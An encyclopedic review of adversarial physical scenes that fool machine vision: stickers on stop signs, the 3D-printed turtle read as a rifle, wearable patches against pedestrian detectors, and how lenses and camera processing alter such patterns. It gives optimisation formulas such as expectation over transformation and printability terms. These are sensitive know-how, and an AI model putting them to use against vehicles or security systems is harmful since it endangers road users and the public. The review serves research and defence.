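# Adversarial physical scenes and systematic failures of machine vision

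## What is an adversarial physical scene?

An adversarial physical scene is a real arrangement of objects, surfaces or light that someone has designed to make a vision system make a mistake. The system might be a driver-assistance feature in a car, a warehouse robot, a face-recognition gate or a chatbot that answers questions about photographs. A camera records the scene, and a trained model turns the recording into a judgement, such as "this is a stop sign", "the road ahead is clear" or "the wall is ten metres away". The designer changes only what the camera records, not the software.

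Researchers have built such scenes out of very different things. Sorted by what the designer changes, they fall into four kinds:

- printed surfaces, such as a patterned sticker on a road sign;
- manipulated light, such as a torch beam or a shadow falling across that sign;
- deceptive geometry, such as a mural that makes a blank wall look like more street;
- misleading text or object arrangement, such as a paper label with the wrong name on a piece of fruit.

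These categories overlap (a mural is also a painted surface), and other authors divide the field differently. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) organises it around the "adversarial medium", the object that carries the misleading pattern. This works well for stickers and clothing, but less well for a room of ordinary furniture in an odd arrangement, where no single object carries the pattern.

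All four kinds act before the camera forms an image. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) uses this timing to distinguish physical attacks from digital ones, which edit the pixels afterward. A digital attacker can set every pixel exactly but needs access to the device or its data. Someone with a sticker doesn't need that access but has less precise control over the image.

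A third group of attacks disturbs the camera's hardware. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, lists acoustic and electromagnetic interference in this group, separately from altered objects. Such interference falls outside this report's subject because it changes nothing in the camera's view. A transparent film stuck over the lens, which Wei and colleagues count as a physical attack, is a borderline case.

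### From the scene to the decision

When a car approaches a stop sign with a patterned sticker at dusk, the sign is lit by both the sky and the headlamps, and the colours it reflects depend on the lamps as much as on the ink. Glare can hide part of the pattern, and a shadow can add a false edge. The camera lens then blurs fine detail slightly as it focuses the light, and a bright source near the edge of the view can spread haze over the whole frame.

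The sensor behind the lens measures light on a finite grid of pixels, with some noise. A distant sticker covers only a few pixels, and very bright areas saturate to plain white. Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which records image rows one after another, so a flickering lamp can leave stripes in the image that a person at the scene would not notice. The image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, then turns the raw readings into a finished image by filling in colour, balancing white, suppressing noise and sharpening edges. Any of these steps can erase or exaggerate a pattern.

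The neural network receives only the resulting grid of numbers. Training has tied certain combinations of numbers to "stop sign" and others to "speed limit", and if the sticker pushes the grid towards the wrong combination, the network outputs the wrong label. The effect of that error depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes a pipeline of perception, planning and control in which each module relies on the previous one being correct. A perception error can therefore lead to a bad trajectory forecast and then to sudden braking or a collision. It can also disappear, for instance if the planner averages a single misread frame with fifty correct ones.

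Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compress this path into a formula. For a digital attack the model's input is simply $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the ordinary image and $\delta$ the change that the attacker computed. For a physical one it is

$$x_{adv}^{p} = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ stands for manufacturing (printing the pattern, say), $\mathcal{R}$ for re-sampling by the camera, and $c$ for the conditions of the moment, such as weather, angle and distance. The attacker chooses $\delta$, but the model receives what is left of it after a printer, a street and a camera have had their turn. Printer resolution, paper and camera quality all affect how much survives. This is also why physical patterns tend to be bold. Digital attacks usually keep $\delta$ too small for people to notice, whereas Wang and colleagues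 ask of a physical pattern only that it not be conspicuous. (The additive form suits a sticker. A room with slanted walls is not, in any useful sense, a normal room plus a pattern.)

### Adversarial examples, access and success

Research on adversarial physical scenes grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. These inputs usually still look normal to a person. The direction of the change to an input matters more than its size. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) cites earlier work showing that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

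A good direction is easiest to find with full access to the model. In a white-box attack, the designer can inspect the model's internals and calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the designer can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions and are mainly used to test a system against the worst case. It also describes a range of gray-box attacks between the two, such as those in which the designer knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

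A black-box designer often relies on transfer, in which a scene designed against one model also affects a different model. The designer usually obtains or trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and then tries the result on the real target. According to one explanation that NIST reports, attacks transfer because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and other machines that act in the world, lists transfer, repeated queries and surrogate models as the methods available to a black-box attacker. Transfer probably matters more for physical scenes than for digital ones, because driving past a sign a thousand times is much more expensive than sending a thousand queries to a web service.

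Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the scene causes the intended error. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a trial. Suppose a car approaches an altered stop sign ten times, and each time the camera takes 100 frames and the model misreads the sign in 60 of them. The success rate per frame is 60%. The rate per approach could be 100% if one misreading is enough to make the car drive on, or zero if one correct reading is enough to make it stop. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of hijacking autonomous vehicles, therefore argues for judging attacks by driving outcomes as well as single-frame accuracy.

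An average success rate also hides the conditions under which an attack works. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested adversarial patches in computer reconstructions of real places. These patches are printed patterns that cover part of the view and that an optimiser has tuned to change a model's output. The paper replaces the single rate with an "operational envelope", the set of viewpoints, distances and camera settings at which a given patch works. Patches that succeeded from the view their designers had chosen often failed outside a narrow envelope around it.

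### When a failure is systematic

An adversarial physical scene exploits systematic failures, which are errors that recur whenever the same conditions recur. Nobody can build a scene around an error that a vision model makes once, on one noisy frame, and never repeats. The term "systematic failure" comes from engineering. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, adds that one can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, and that its cause lies in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance of the item. A stricter definition, in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), ties the failure deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can remove, so restarting the system or taking a second photo from the same spot will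 not help. For a trained model, the "design" presumably includes the training data.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, make this harder to see because their answers vary from run to run. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) measured this variation by having six models follow paths through the same 300 images three times and report the colours along each path as an eight-colour sequence. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Independent guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences. In the remaining cases the wrong sequences differed, so chance plays some part. The study used test images, not physical scenes.

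A failure can be systematic even if it occurs only under narrow conditions, as when a patch fools a vision system at eight metres but not at twelve.

Some adversarial scenes are made with an optimiser, a program that adjusts a pattern step by step until the model's output changes, but others need only paint or a costume. NIST describes a real attack in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred their images instead of using optimisation. That attack was digital, but it seems likely that physical attacks can also succeed with little effort.

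The same failures occur without an adversary. ImageNet-A is a collection of "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photographs that models misclassify with high confidence. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) hypothesizes that many contain a texture the model strongly associates with another class of object. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) extended the idea to object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them, and used human annotators to remove images with faulty labels or objects that were not obvious.

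NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records an investigation by the US road-safety regulator into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. The regulator identified nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. It is concerned about conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, which significantly degrade camera performance. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the impairment, or to alert the driver to it, until immediately before impact. These scenes were not adversarial, since nobody creates low sun to fool a camera, but the crashes fit the pattern of a systematic failure because similar conditions led to similar errors. The regulator has not reached a final finding, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still seeking data from Tesla in July 2026.

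### The first printed photographs

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed a file straight into the model. They didn't know whether the examples would still cause errors when photographed, and had reason to doubt it, because the changes were tiny and depended on exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing adversarial images on an office printer and photographing them with a phone.

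Their target was Inception v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They had full access to it. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the researchers capped the change to any pixel at a limit $\epsilon$ of 2, 4, 8 or 16, which a viewer perceives as slight noise if at all. They compared three ways of computing the change. The "fast" method takes one step:

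$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

$J$ measures the model's error on the true class $y_{true}$. The gradient $\nabla_X J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases that error, and every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for that image, so the model might classify a dog as an aeroplane.

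They printed altered and unaltered versions side by side, photographed the sheets by hand under normal indoor lighting with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and had software crop and straighten each picture. Each combination of method and $\epsilon$ used 102 randomly chosen images. These are the results for $\epsilon = 16$, as the share of images whose correct class was the model's first guess:

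| Method | Altered, original file | Altered, photo of print | Unaltered, photo of print | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The model classified some images correctly before alteration and wrongly after it. The destruction rate is the share of these that it classified correctly again once they were printed and photographed. Printing hardly weakened the fast method, and the model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the photographed prints. But it also misclassified about a fifth of the unaltered prints (third column). Most of those errors were not due to printing, since the model had already misclassified 14.7% of the unaltered files. The alteration itself therefore accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate on the altered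 prints.

The least-likely class method was the strongest attack on image files but the weakest on prints. It cut the model's accuracy to 1% on the files, but accuracy on its photographed prints was only 11 points lower than on unaltered prints, and only one point lower at $\epsilon = 4$. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. A second experiment fits that explanation. They selected images on which the digital attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence, expecting these to be the attacker's best case. They were for the fast method, and the model classified only 5.1% of the photographed prints correctly. But both iterative attacks survived printing less often on these images than on random ones.

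To find out which part of the process undoes adversarial examples, the researchers applied simple edits to 1,000 images. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative ones. The researchers also showed a few prints to a phone app running a different model, and the app misclassified them too. This demonstrated black-box transfer, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

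It is unclear how far this generalises. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) objected that such prints seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in lighting, distance or angle. Kurakin and colleagues had called their figures a lower bound because their attacks did not account for the camera.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) revisited the experiment with six images, a newer phone and the same four limits on pixel change. This time the purely digital attacks failed because printing destroyed the alterations, and the model classified the photographs correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 result for the fast method, and six images are too few to explain the difference. When the researchers computed the alterations from the model's predictions on printed and photographed images, accuracy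 fell to zero in many cases. The same alterations worked poorly on the original files.

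## How is a printed pattern made to work from many viewpoints?

Kurakin and colleagues photographed their prints from roughly straight ahead. A camera on a moving car keeps changing position, and a pattern tuned to one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. For example, in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix, a group mostly at MIT, altered a photograph of a tabby cat until Inception v3 labelled it guacamole. When they rotated the altered picture slightly, the network labelled it a tabby cat again.

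An optimiser that works from one photograph tunes every pixel to that photograph. In a photograph of a cat, it might brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour because, in that arrangement, the small changes combine to make the network classify the image as "guacamole". When the picture is rotated, each new pixel blends several old ones. The brightened and darkened neighbours partly cancel, and what remains of the changes lands elsewhere on the grid, where it may have little effect or the opposite one. Moving the camera back does similar damage because several pixels merge into one. The cat remains recognisable because its outline and fur cover thousands of pixels.

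### Averaging over viewpoints

The same group's solution was to simulate the camera's movement while computing the pattern. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary attack looks for the altered image that makes the wrong label most probable. EOT looks for the one that makes it most probable on average, over many simulated views:

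$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon$$

- $x$ is the original image or surface, and $x'$ the altered version that the optimiser is looking for.
- $t$ is one transformation, such as "rotate by ten degrees and darken a little", and $t(x')$ is what the model receives after it.
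- $T$ is the distribution from which the designer draws transformations, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over those draws.
- $y_t$ is the wrong label that the designer wants. (The subscript stands for "target" and has nothing to do with the transformation $t$.)
- $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives to that label.
- $d$ measures the visible difference between two images, and $\epsilon$ is the most difference that the designer allows.

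Computing the average over every possible view is infeasible, so at each step the optimiser draws a few transformations at random and applies them to the current pattern. It calculates how each pixel of the pattern affects the wrong label's probability in each view, then changes the pattern in the direction that raises that probability on average. Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit $\epsilon$ on the average difference with a penalty, subtracting that difference multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. They measured the difference after the transformation, in a colour space where distances roughly match the colour differences people perceive.

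Suppose there are only three viewpoints and two candidate patterns, and that these are the probabilities of the wrong label:

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.54 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

For A, the average is (−0.01 − 2.30 − 2.30) / 3, using natural logarithms. An attack computed from view 1 alone would produce A, which works almost perfectly in that view but hardly at all in the other two. EOT produces B, which makes the wrong label rank first in all three views because that label's probability, 0.70, is more than half.

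A plain average of the probabilities would also favour B here (0.70 against 0.40). The logarithm matters more when a pattern has a very low probability at one angle. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 have a plain average of 0.66, close to B's, but an average log-probability of −1.54, as bad as A's.

Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to be more visible to work across a wider range of transformations. For example, a pattern that only has to survive rotation can be subtler than one that must also survive shifting and rescaling. If the range is too wide, no pattern works. EOT also provides no guarantee for conditions outside $T$, so a designer who simulated only daylight has no particular reason to expect the pattern to work at dusk.

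The method worked very well for transformations drawn from $T$. The researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures to make the network give each one a randomly chosen wrong label, then tested each picture under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, zoom, shift, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the intended label in 96.4% of these views and the correct one in 0.9%. It had labelled the unaltered pictures correctly in 70% of views.

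### The turtle that became a rifle

A change of viewpoint does little more than stretch, turn and shift a flat picture. A solid object is harder to handle because, as it turns, some of its surface disappears from view and the rest foreshortens. Athalye and colleagues let $x$ be the object's texture (the colours on its surface) and $t$ be a complete computer rendering of the object from a random angle. For any fixed pose, each pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant for the background. The whole rendering is therefore $Mx + b$, where the matrix $M$ holds the weights and $b$ holds the background constants. This makes it easy to trace an error in the image back to the texture, though the program has to recompute $M$ and $b$ for every new pose.

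One test used ten digital objects with 20 target labels each. Over 100 random poses per object and label, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average, though the rate was far lower for some combinations.

Then they 3D-printed two objects in colour, a turtle meant to read as a rifle and a baseball meant to read as an espresso. For these they added camera noise, changes of lighting and colour errors to the simulated transformations, because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately and differently from print to print. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it about:

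| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (as rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (as espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled ordinary prints of the same objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle, so the texture seems to have pushed the network towards related classes even when it missed the target itself.

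In its post, labsix wrote that the network classifies the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the measured rate was 82%. The physical tests used two objects, hand-chosen angles, and one network to which the designers had full access. Still, some researchers had argued before this work that changes of viewpoint would protect real systems, and two objects are enough to refute that general claim.

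### A patch for any scene

The turtle's texture works only on that turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that someone could print once and put down anywhere. They gave up on keeping the change subtle and let a patch replace part of the picture completely. They also extended the average to cover backgrounds and positions:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\, l,\, x}\left[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, t, l, x))\right]$$

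Here $p$ is the patch and $y_t$ is again the target label. The operator $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch and pastes it at location $l$ in a picture $x$. The optimiser draws $t$, $l$ and $x$ at random at every step, so the patch can't depend on anything in a particular background.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks at once, with "toaster" as the target. For a black-box test they trained a patch on four of the networks and tried it on the fifth. Each test pasted the patch at random places into 400 pictures, at a range of sizes. As a control they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did much worse than any of the optimised patches. That comparison rules out the dull explanation that the networks were simply recognising a picture of a toaster. (The researchers' own explanation is that the patch is more salient to the network than any real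 object, which is a claim about what networks learn.)

The physical demonstration is famous, but the evidence is rather thin. The network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues report no success rate over repeated physical trials. They also tried the patch on a phone app whose model they had not used in training, and it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer can reproduce.

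### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A screen can show colours that ink on paper can't, and when a designer sends such a colour to a printer, something duller comes out. The usual remedy is to add a non-printability score (NPS) to the quantity that the optimiser minimises:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

$R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern $\delta$, and $P$ is a list of printable colours. For each colour $\hat{p}$ in the pattern, the score multiplies together the distances from $\hat{p}$ to each colour $p'$ on the list. If $\hat{p}$ is on the list, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from every colour on the list adds a large penalty.

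A second term, total variation (TV), penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

For each pixel, $v$ is the difference in value from the pixel below it, and $h$ is the difference from the pixel to its right. A plain red square scores zero, while a checkerboard of single pixels scores very high. A smooth pattern loses less when printed or seen from a distance, because blending two similar neighbouring pixels changes them little. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) attributes both terms to an attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames.

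Athalye and colleagues had dealt with colour differently. Instead of keeping a list of printable colours, they treated the printer's error as one more random transformation, so the optimiser produced patterns whose exact shades did not matter much. This suits a printer whose error varies from print to print, but a list is suitable if the printer's limits are stable and known.

### The altered stop sign

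Road signs raise a further difficulty, which is that the designer can alter the sign but not the street behind it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore confined the pattern with a mask:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} J\left(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\right)$$

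The mask $M_x$ equals 1 where the pattern $\delta$ may appear and 0 elsewhere. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, limits the size of the change. In the last term, $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, $T_i$ turns and shifts the pattern along with the sign, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $J$ measures how far its answer is from the target label $y^*$. The collection $X^V$ contains real photographs from different distances and angles as well as synthetic variations. Athalye and colleagues had used only synthetic variations, which Eykholt and colleagues thought could miss subtle physical effects.

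They built two sign classifiers, one trained on American signs (LISA-CNN, 91% accurate) and one on German signs with American stop signs swapped in (GTSRB-CNN, 95.7%). The first test used still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the second, they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the intended speed limit and labelled the unaltered sign correctly.

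| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. In one close-up, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30. The graffiti-style stickers failed in five of the 15 photographs, all from the two shortest distances, so the classifier did better at close range.

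The larger reservation is that the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classification, so that it lined up with the pictures used to compute the stickers. With looser, partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A car would need a detector to find the sign automatically, and this experiment did not include one.

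### Patterns on clothing

Designing a pattern for a shirt is harder than for a sign or a turtle because a shirt changes shape as the wearer moves. Rotating and scaling a flat pattern can't imitate a fold that hides one part of it and stretches another. Designers of wearable patterns therefore keep the EOT objective and add cloth deformation to the list of transformations. Bagley and colleagues mention several ways to simulate this, including simulated creases, textures tiled over a 3D body, and the thin-plate spline, which is a smooth warp. The designer specifies where a set of points on the flat pattern end up on the wrinkled shirt, and the spline bends everything in between to fit. Sampling many such warps favours patterns that don't depend on the shirt hanging flat.

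Distance is a problem for wearable patterns even without folds. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), people wore printed patches in front of a camera, and the patches were most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres. The paper calls these distances moderate, which may be true for a security gate, but a car has to detect a pedestrian from much further away.

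### Surviving distance and going unnoticed

The 2017 methods are still in use. *AdvScene* (2026) lists EOT, masks, TV and NPS among the common tools of patch design. Recent work mostly changes which patterns the optimiser can produce and how closely the simulation matches a real print.

TV makes a pattern smoother, but fine detail can still be lost when the camera moves back or the software shrinks the picture. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes uniform grey when reduced to half its width and height, while one made of large blocks keeps most of its structure. To make patches less sensitive to scale, Bagley and colleagues built them from superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels of similar colour, each filled with its average colour.

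Earlier designers fixed the clusters before optimising. Bagley and colleagues regroup the pixels during optimisation. This is mathematically awkward because a pixel either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, and a yes-or-no assignment has no useful gradient. They therefore hold the assignments fixed within each step. Each pixel's gradient is then the average over its cluster, so the pixels in a cluster move together, and the cluster boundaries can shift when the program next regroups the pixels.

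They tested the patches digitally on pictures of people, using YOLOv2, an older object detector. The score is average precision, which falls when the detector misses people or reports false ones, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 92.2 |
| Older patch, no clusters | 25.0 |
| Clusters added after optimisation | 30.6 |
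| Clusters throughout optimisation | 16.3 |

Clustering helped only when it was part of the optimisation. The same experiments cast some doubt on the older terms, TV and NPS. Including TV made almost no difference to the digital results. Leaving out NPS weakened the older patch, from 25.0 to 44.6. This is odd because NPS only restricts the choice of colours, which should not strengthen a digital attack. The difference may just be variation between training runs.

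Bagley and colleagues tested the patches physically by displaying them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The clustered patches worked better than the older one at most distances, but their effect was erratic and tended to weaken with distance. With real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch failed in most positions. The researchers also tried the patches physically on detectors other than YOLOv2 and found the results too weak to report. Because the patches were shown on a screen, the experiment did not test how well the clusters survive printing.

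Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, were more concerned with keeping the pattern from being noticed by people. Stickers across the middle of a sign are effective but conspicuous, so the team confined the pattern to a thin ring along the sign's edge and left the symbol untouched. A neural network generates the ring, and its training rewards both a wrong classification and a match with the sign's own colour and texture. The training also uses EOT.

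In digital tests on four classifiers, the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. The researchers then printed altered signs designed against one of the classifiers and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. That classifier misread 78.3% of the photographs, and the other three misread between 43.3% and 51.7%. This is substantial transfer for a pattern that leaves the symbol intact. However, success fell with distance even over that one-metre range, and the researchers had picked the samples that transferred best in the digital tests, printed the signs on A4 paper, and cropped the photographs.

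### When the simulation picks the wrong pattern

EOT produces an effective pattern only if the simulated views resemble the real ones. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it, using a detector that views cars from above. In simulation the strips worked better, lowering the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for the roof patch. When the patterns were printed and tested on a side street, the roof patch worked better. It reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. The roof patch was less effective in a car park in direct sunlight, where it left confidence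 at 51% and 75% of its normal level in two tests.

They also added simulated rain, fog and snow to the transformations. Whether this helps depends on the measure, although they concluded that it does not. Patches trained with weather lowered the detector's confidence less than patches trained without it, but they lowered its average precision more, in every configuration tested.

Colour is easier to measure than weather. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches aimed at robots, trained a small network to predict how printing and photographing shift colours, and used it alongside EOT. Most published work uses a generic list of printable colours. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer and scanned it. The scanned colours were about 46% less vivid than the palette they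 had assumed.

They then optimised patches with identical settings apart from the palette and tested them on rendered aerial pictures. The duller palette strengthened the attack on three of six models trained to outline vehicles, but weakened it on two of four detectors and on a model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes. So a printer's limits can strengthen an attack as well as weaken it, depending on the model under attack.

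Finally, printed versions were stuck on die-cast model cars and photographed from above, with the distance scaled to match. None of the attacks succeeded. The simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate, and the test was too small to rule that out, since its result is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%.

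## How do lenses and in-camera processing change the failure?

Real cameras alter fine patterns in ways that differ between camera models, and some produce a pattern that was never in the scene. Designers who use expectation over transformation usually simulate the viewpoint, the lighting and the printer, but assume that the camera records the result unchanged.

### The sampling limit

The further away an object is, the smaller its image on the sensor. A detail of width $X$ at distance $Z$ covers

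$$w = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. (A 4 mm lens in front of pixels 0.004 mm wide has an $f$ of 1,000.) With that focal length, a 5 mm stripe covers 2.5 pixels at 2 metres but only 0.5 pixels at 10 metres.

A sensor needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes to record them. Stripes 5 mm wide reach that limit at 5 metres. At 10 metres, each pixel covers the width of one light and one dark stripe, so the sensor records uniform grey and later processing cannot recover the stripes.

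Between those distances the camera can record stripes that don't exist. At 8 metres each pixel covers 8 mm of a pattern that repeats every 10 mm. If the stripes are pure white and pure black, five neighbouring pixels might record 62.5%, 62.5%, 50%, 37.5% and 37.5% of full brightness before the sequence repeats. The image then shows faint stripes that repeat every 40 mm, four times as wide as the real ones and with a quarter of their contrast. This effect, called aliasing, also causes the ripples in photographs of finely woven shirts.

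The limit is lower for patterns that differ only in colour. Most sensors have a mosaic of tiny filters, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. Usually half the pixels measure green, a quarter measure red and a quarter measure blue. The red pixels in a row are two apart, so for stripes that differ only in red, the limit drops from 5 metres to 2.5.

The lens softens the pattern before it reaches the sensor, because no lens focuses a point of light to a perfect point. Diffraction spreads the point a little, aberrations (focusing errors caused by the shape and glass of the lens) spread it more, often most towards the edges of the frame, and being out of focus spreads it further still. Engineers describe a lens by the share of contrast it passes at each stripe width. That share falls from nearly all for broad stripes to a small fraction for narrow ones, along a curve that differs for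 every lens. Blur mostly removes detail, though some aberrations also add coloured fringes along edges. Blur can even prevent aliasing by removing fine stripes before the sensor samples them.

### From raw readings to a picture

The sensor passes the ISP a RAW image, with one brightness reading per pixel in one colour. ISPs differ in the order and details of their steps, and manufacturers often keep them secret, but most include these:

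| Step | What it does | Usual effect on a fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Estimates the two colours that each pixel did not measure from its neighbours | Blurs it slightly; can create false colours near the sampling limit |
| Noise reduction | Averages neighbouring pixels that look alike | Erases it if faint; often keeps strong edges |
| Tone mapping | Fits a wide range of brightness into a narrower one | Amplifies it in shadow, weakens it in bright areas |
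| Sharpening | Exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels | Amplifies it; can create halos along edges |
| Compression | Discards fine detail, typically in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | Erases it; can create visible block edges |

Tone mapping often uses a curve that raises each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. Suppose half of a patterned sticker is in shade and receives a tenth as much light as the sunlit half. At the sensor, the difference in brightness between the pattern's light and dark areas is a tenth as large in the shaded half. After the curve is applied, it is more than a third as large, so the ISP has restored much of the contrast lost to the shade.

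Sharpening typically subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds a multiple $k$ of the difference back:

$$I_{sharp} = I + k\,(I - I_{blurred})$$

If the blurred copy has lost the pattern completely, sharpening multiplies the pattern's contrast by $1 + k$. With a sharpening strength of $k = 0.5$, a difference of 10 brightness levels becomes 15. Sharpening can only strengthen what noise reduction has left. Image signal processors commonly smooth more heavily in the dark, where readings are noisier, so the same camera may preserve a faint pattern at noon and erase it at night.

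These effects fit the results of Kurakin and colleagues, who could often undo the subtler alterations with blur or JPEG compression.

### A pattern that fools only one camera

If cameras change patterns in different ways, a designer might be able to make a pattern that deceives one camera but not another, even when both use the same classifier. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) did this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, first for image signal processors (ISPs) and then for lenses.

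They used two hardware ISPs, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ones. One of the software ISPs only demosaiced the image, and the other also smoothed it with a bilateral filter, which averages similar neighbouring pixels but preserves edges. All four fed a ResNet-101 classifier. The researchers first had to fine-tune the classifier on ISP output, because ordinary differences in colour and white balance between ISPs could otherwise have hurt its accuracy.

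To compute an attack, an optimiser uses the gradient, which describes how a small change in each RAW reading affects the final label. A closed ISP chip does not provide this gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network, or "proxy", to imitate each ISP. The proxy demosaics a RAW image and predicts the picture that the chip would produce. Because the proxy is a neural network, the optimiser can trace an error in the label back through it to the RAW image.

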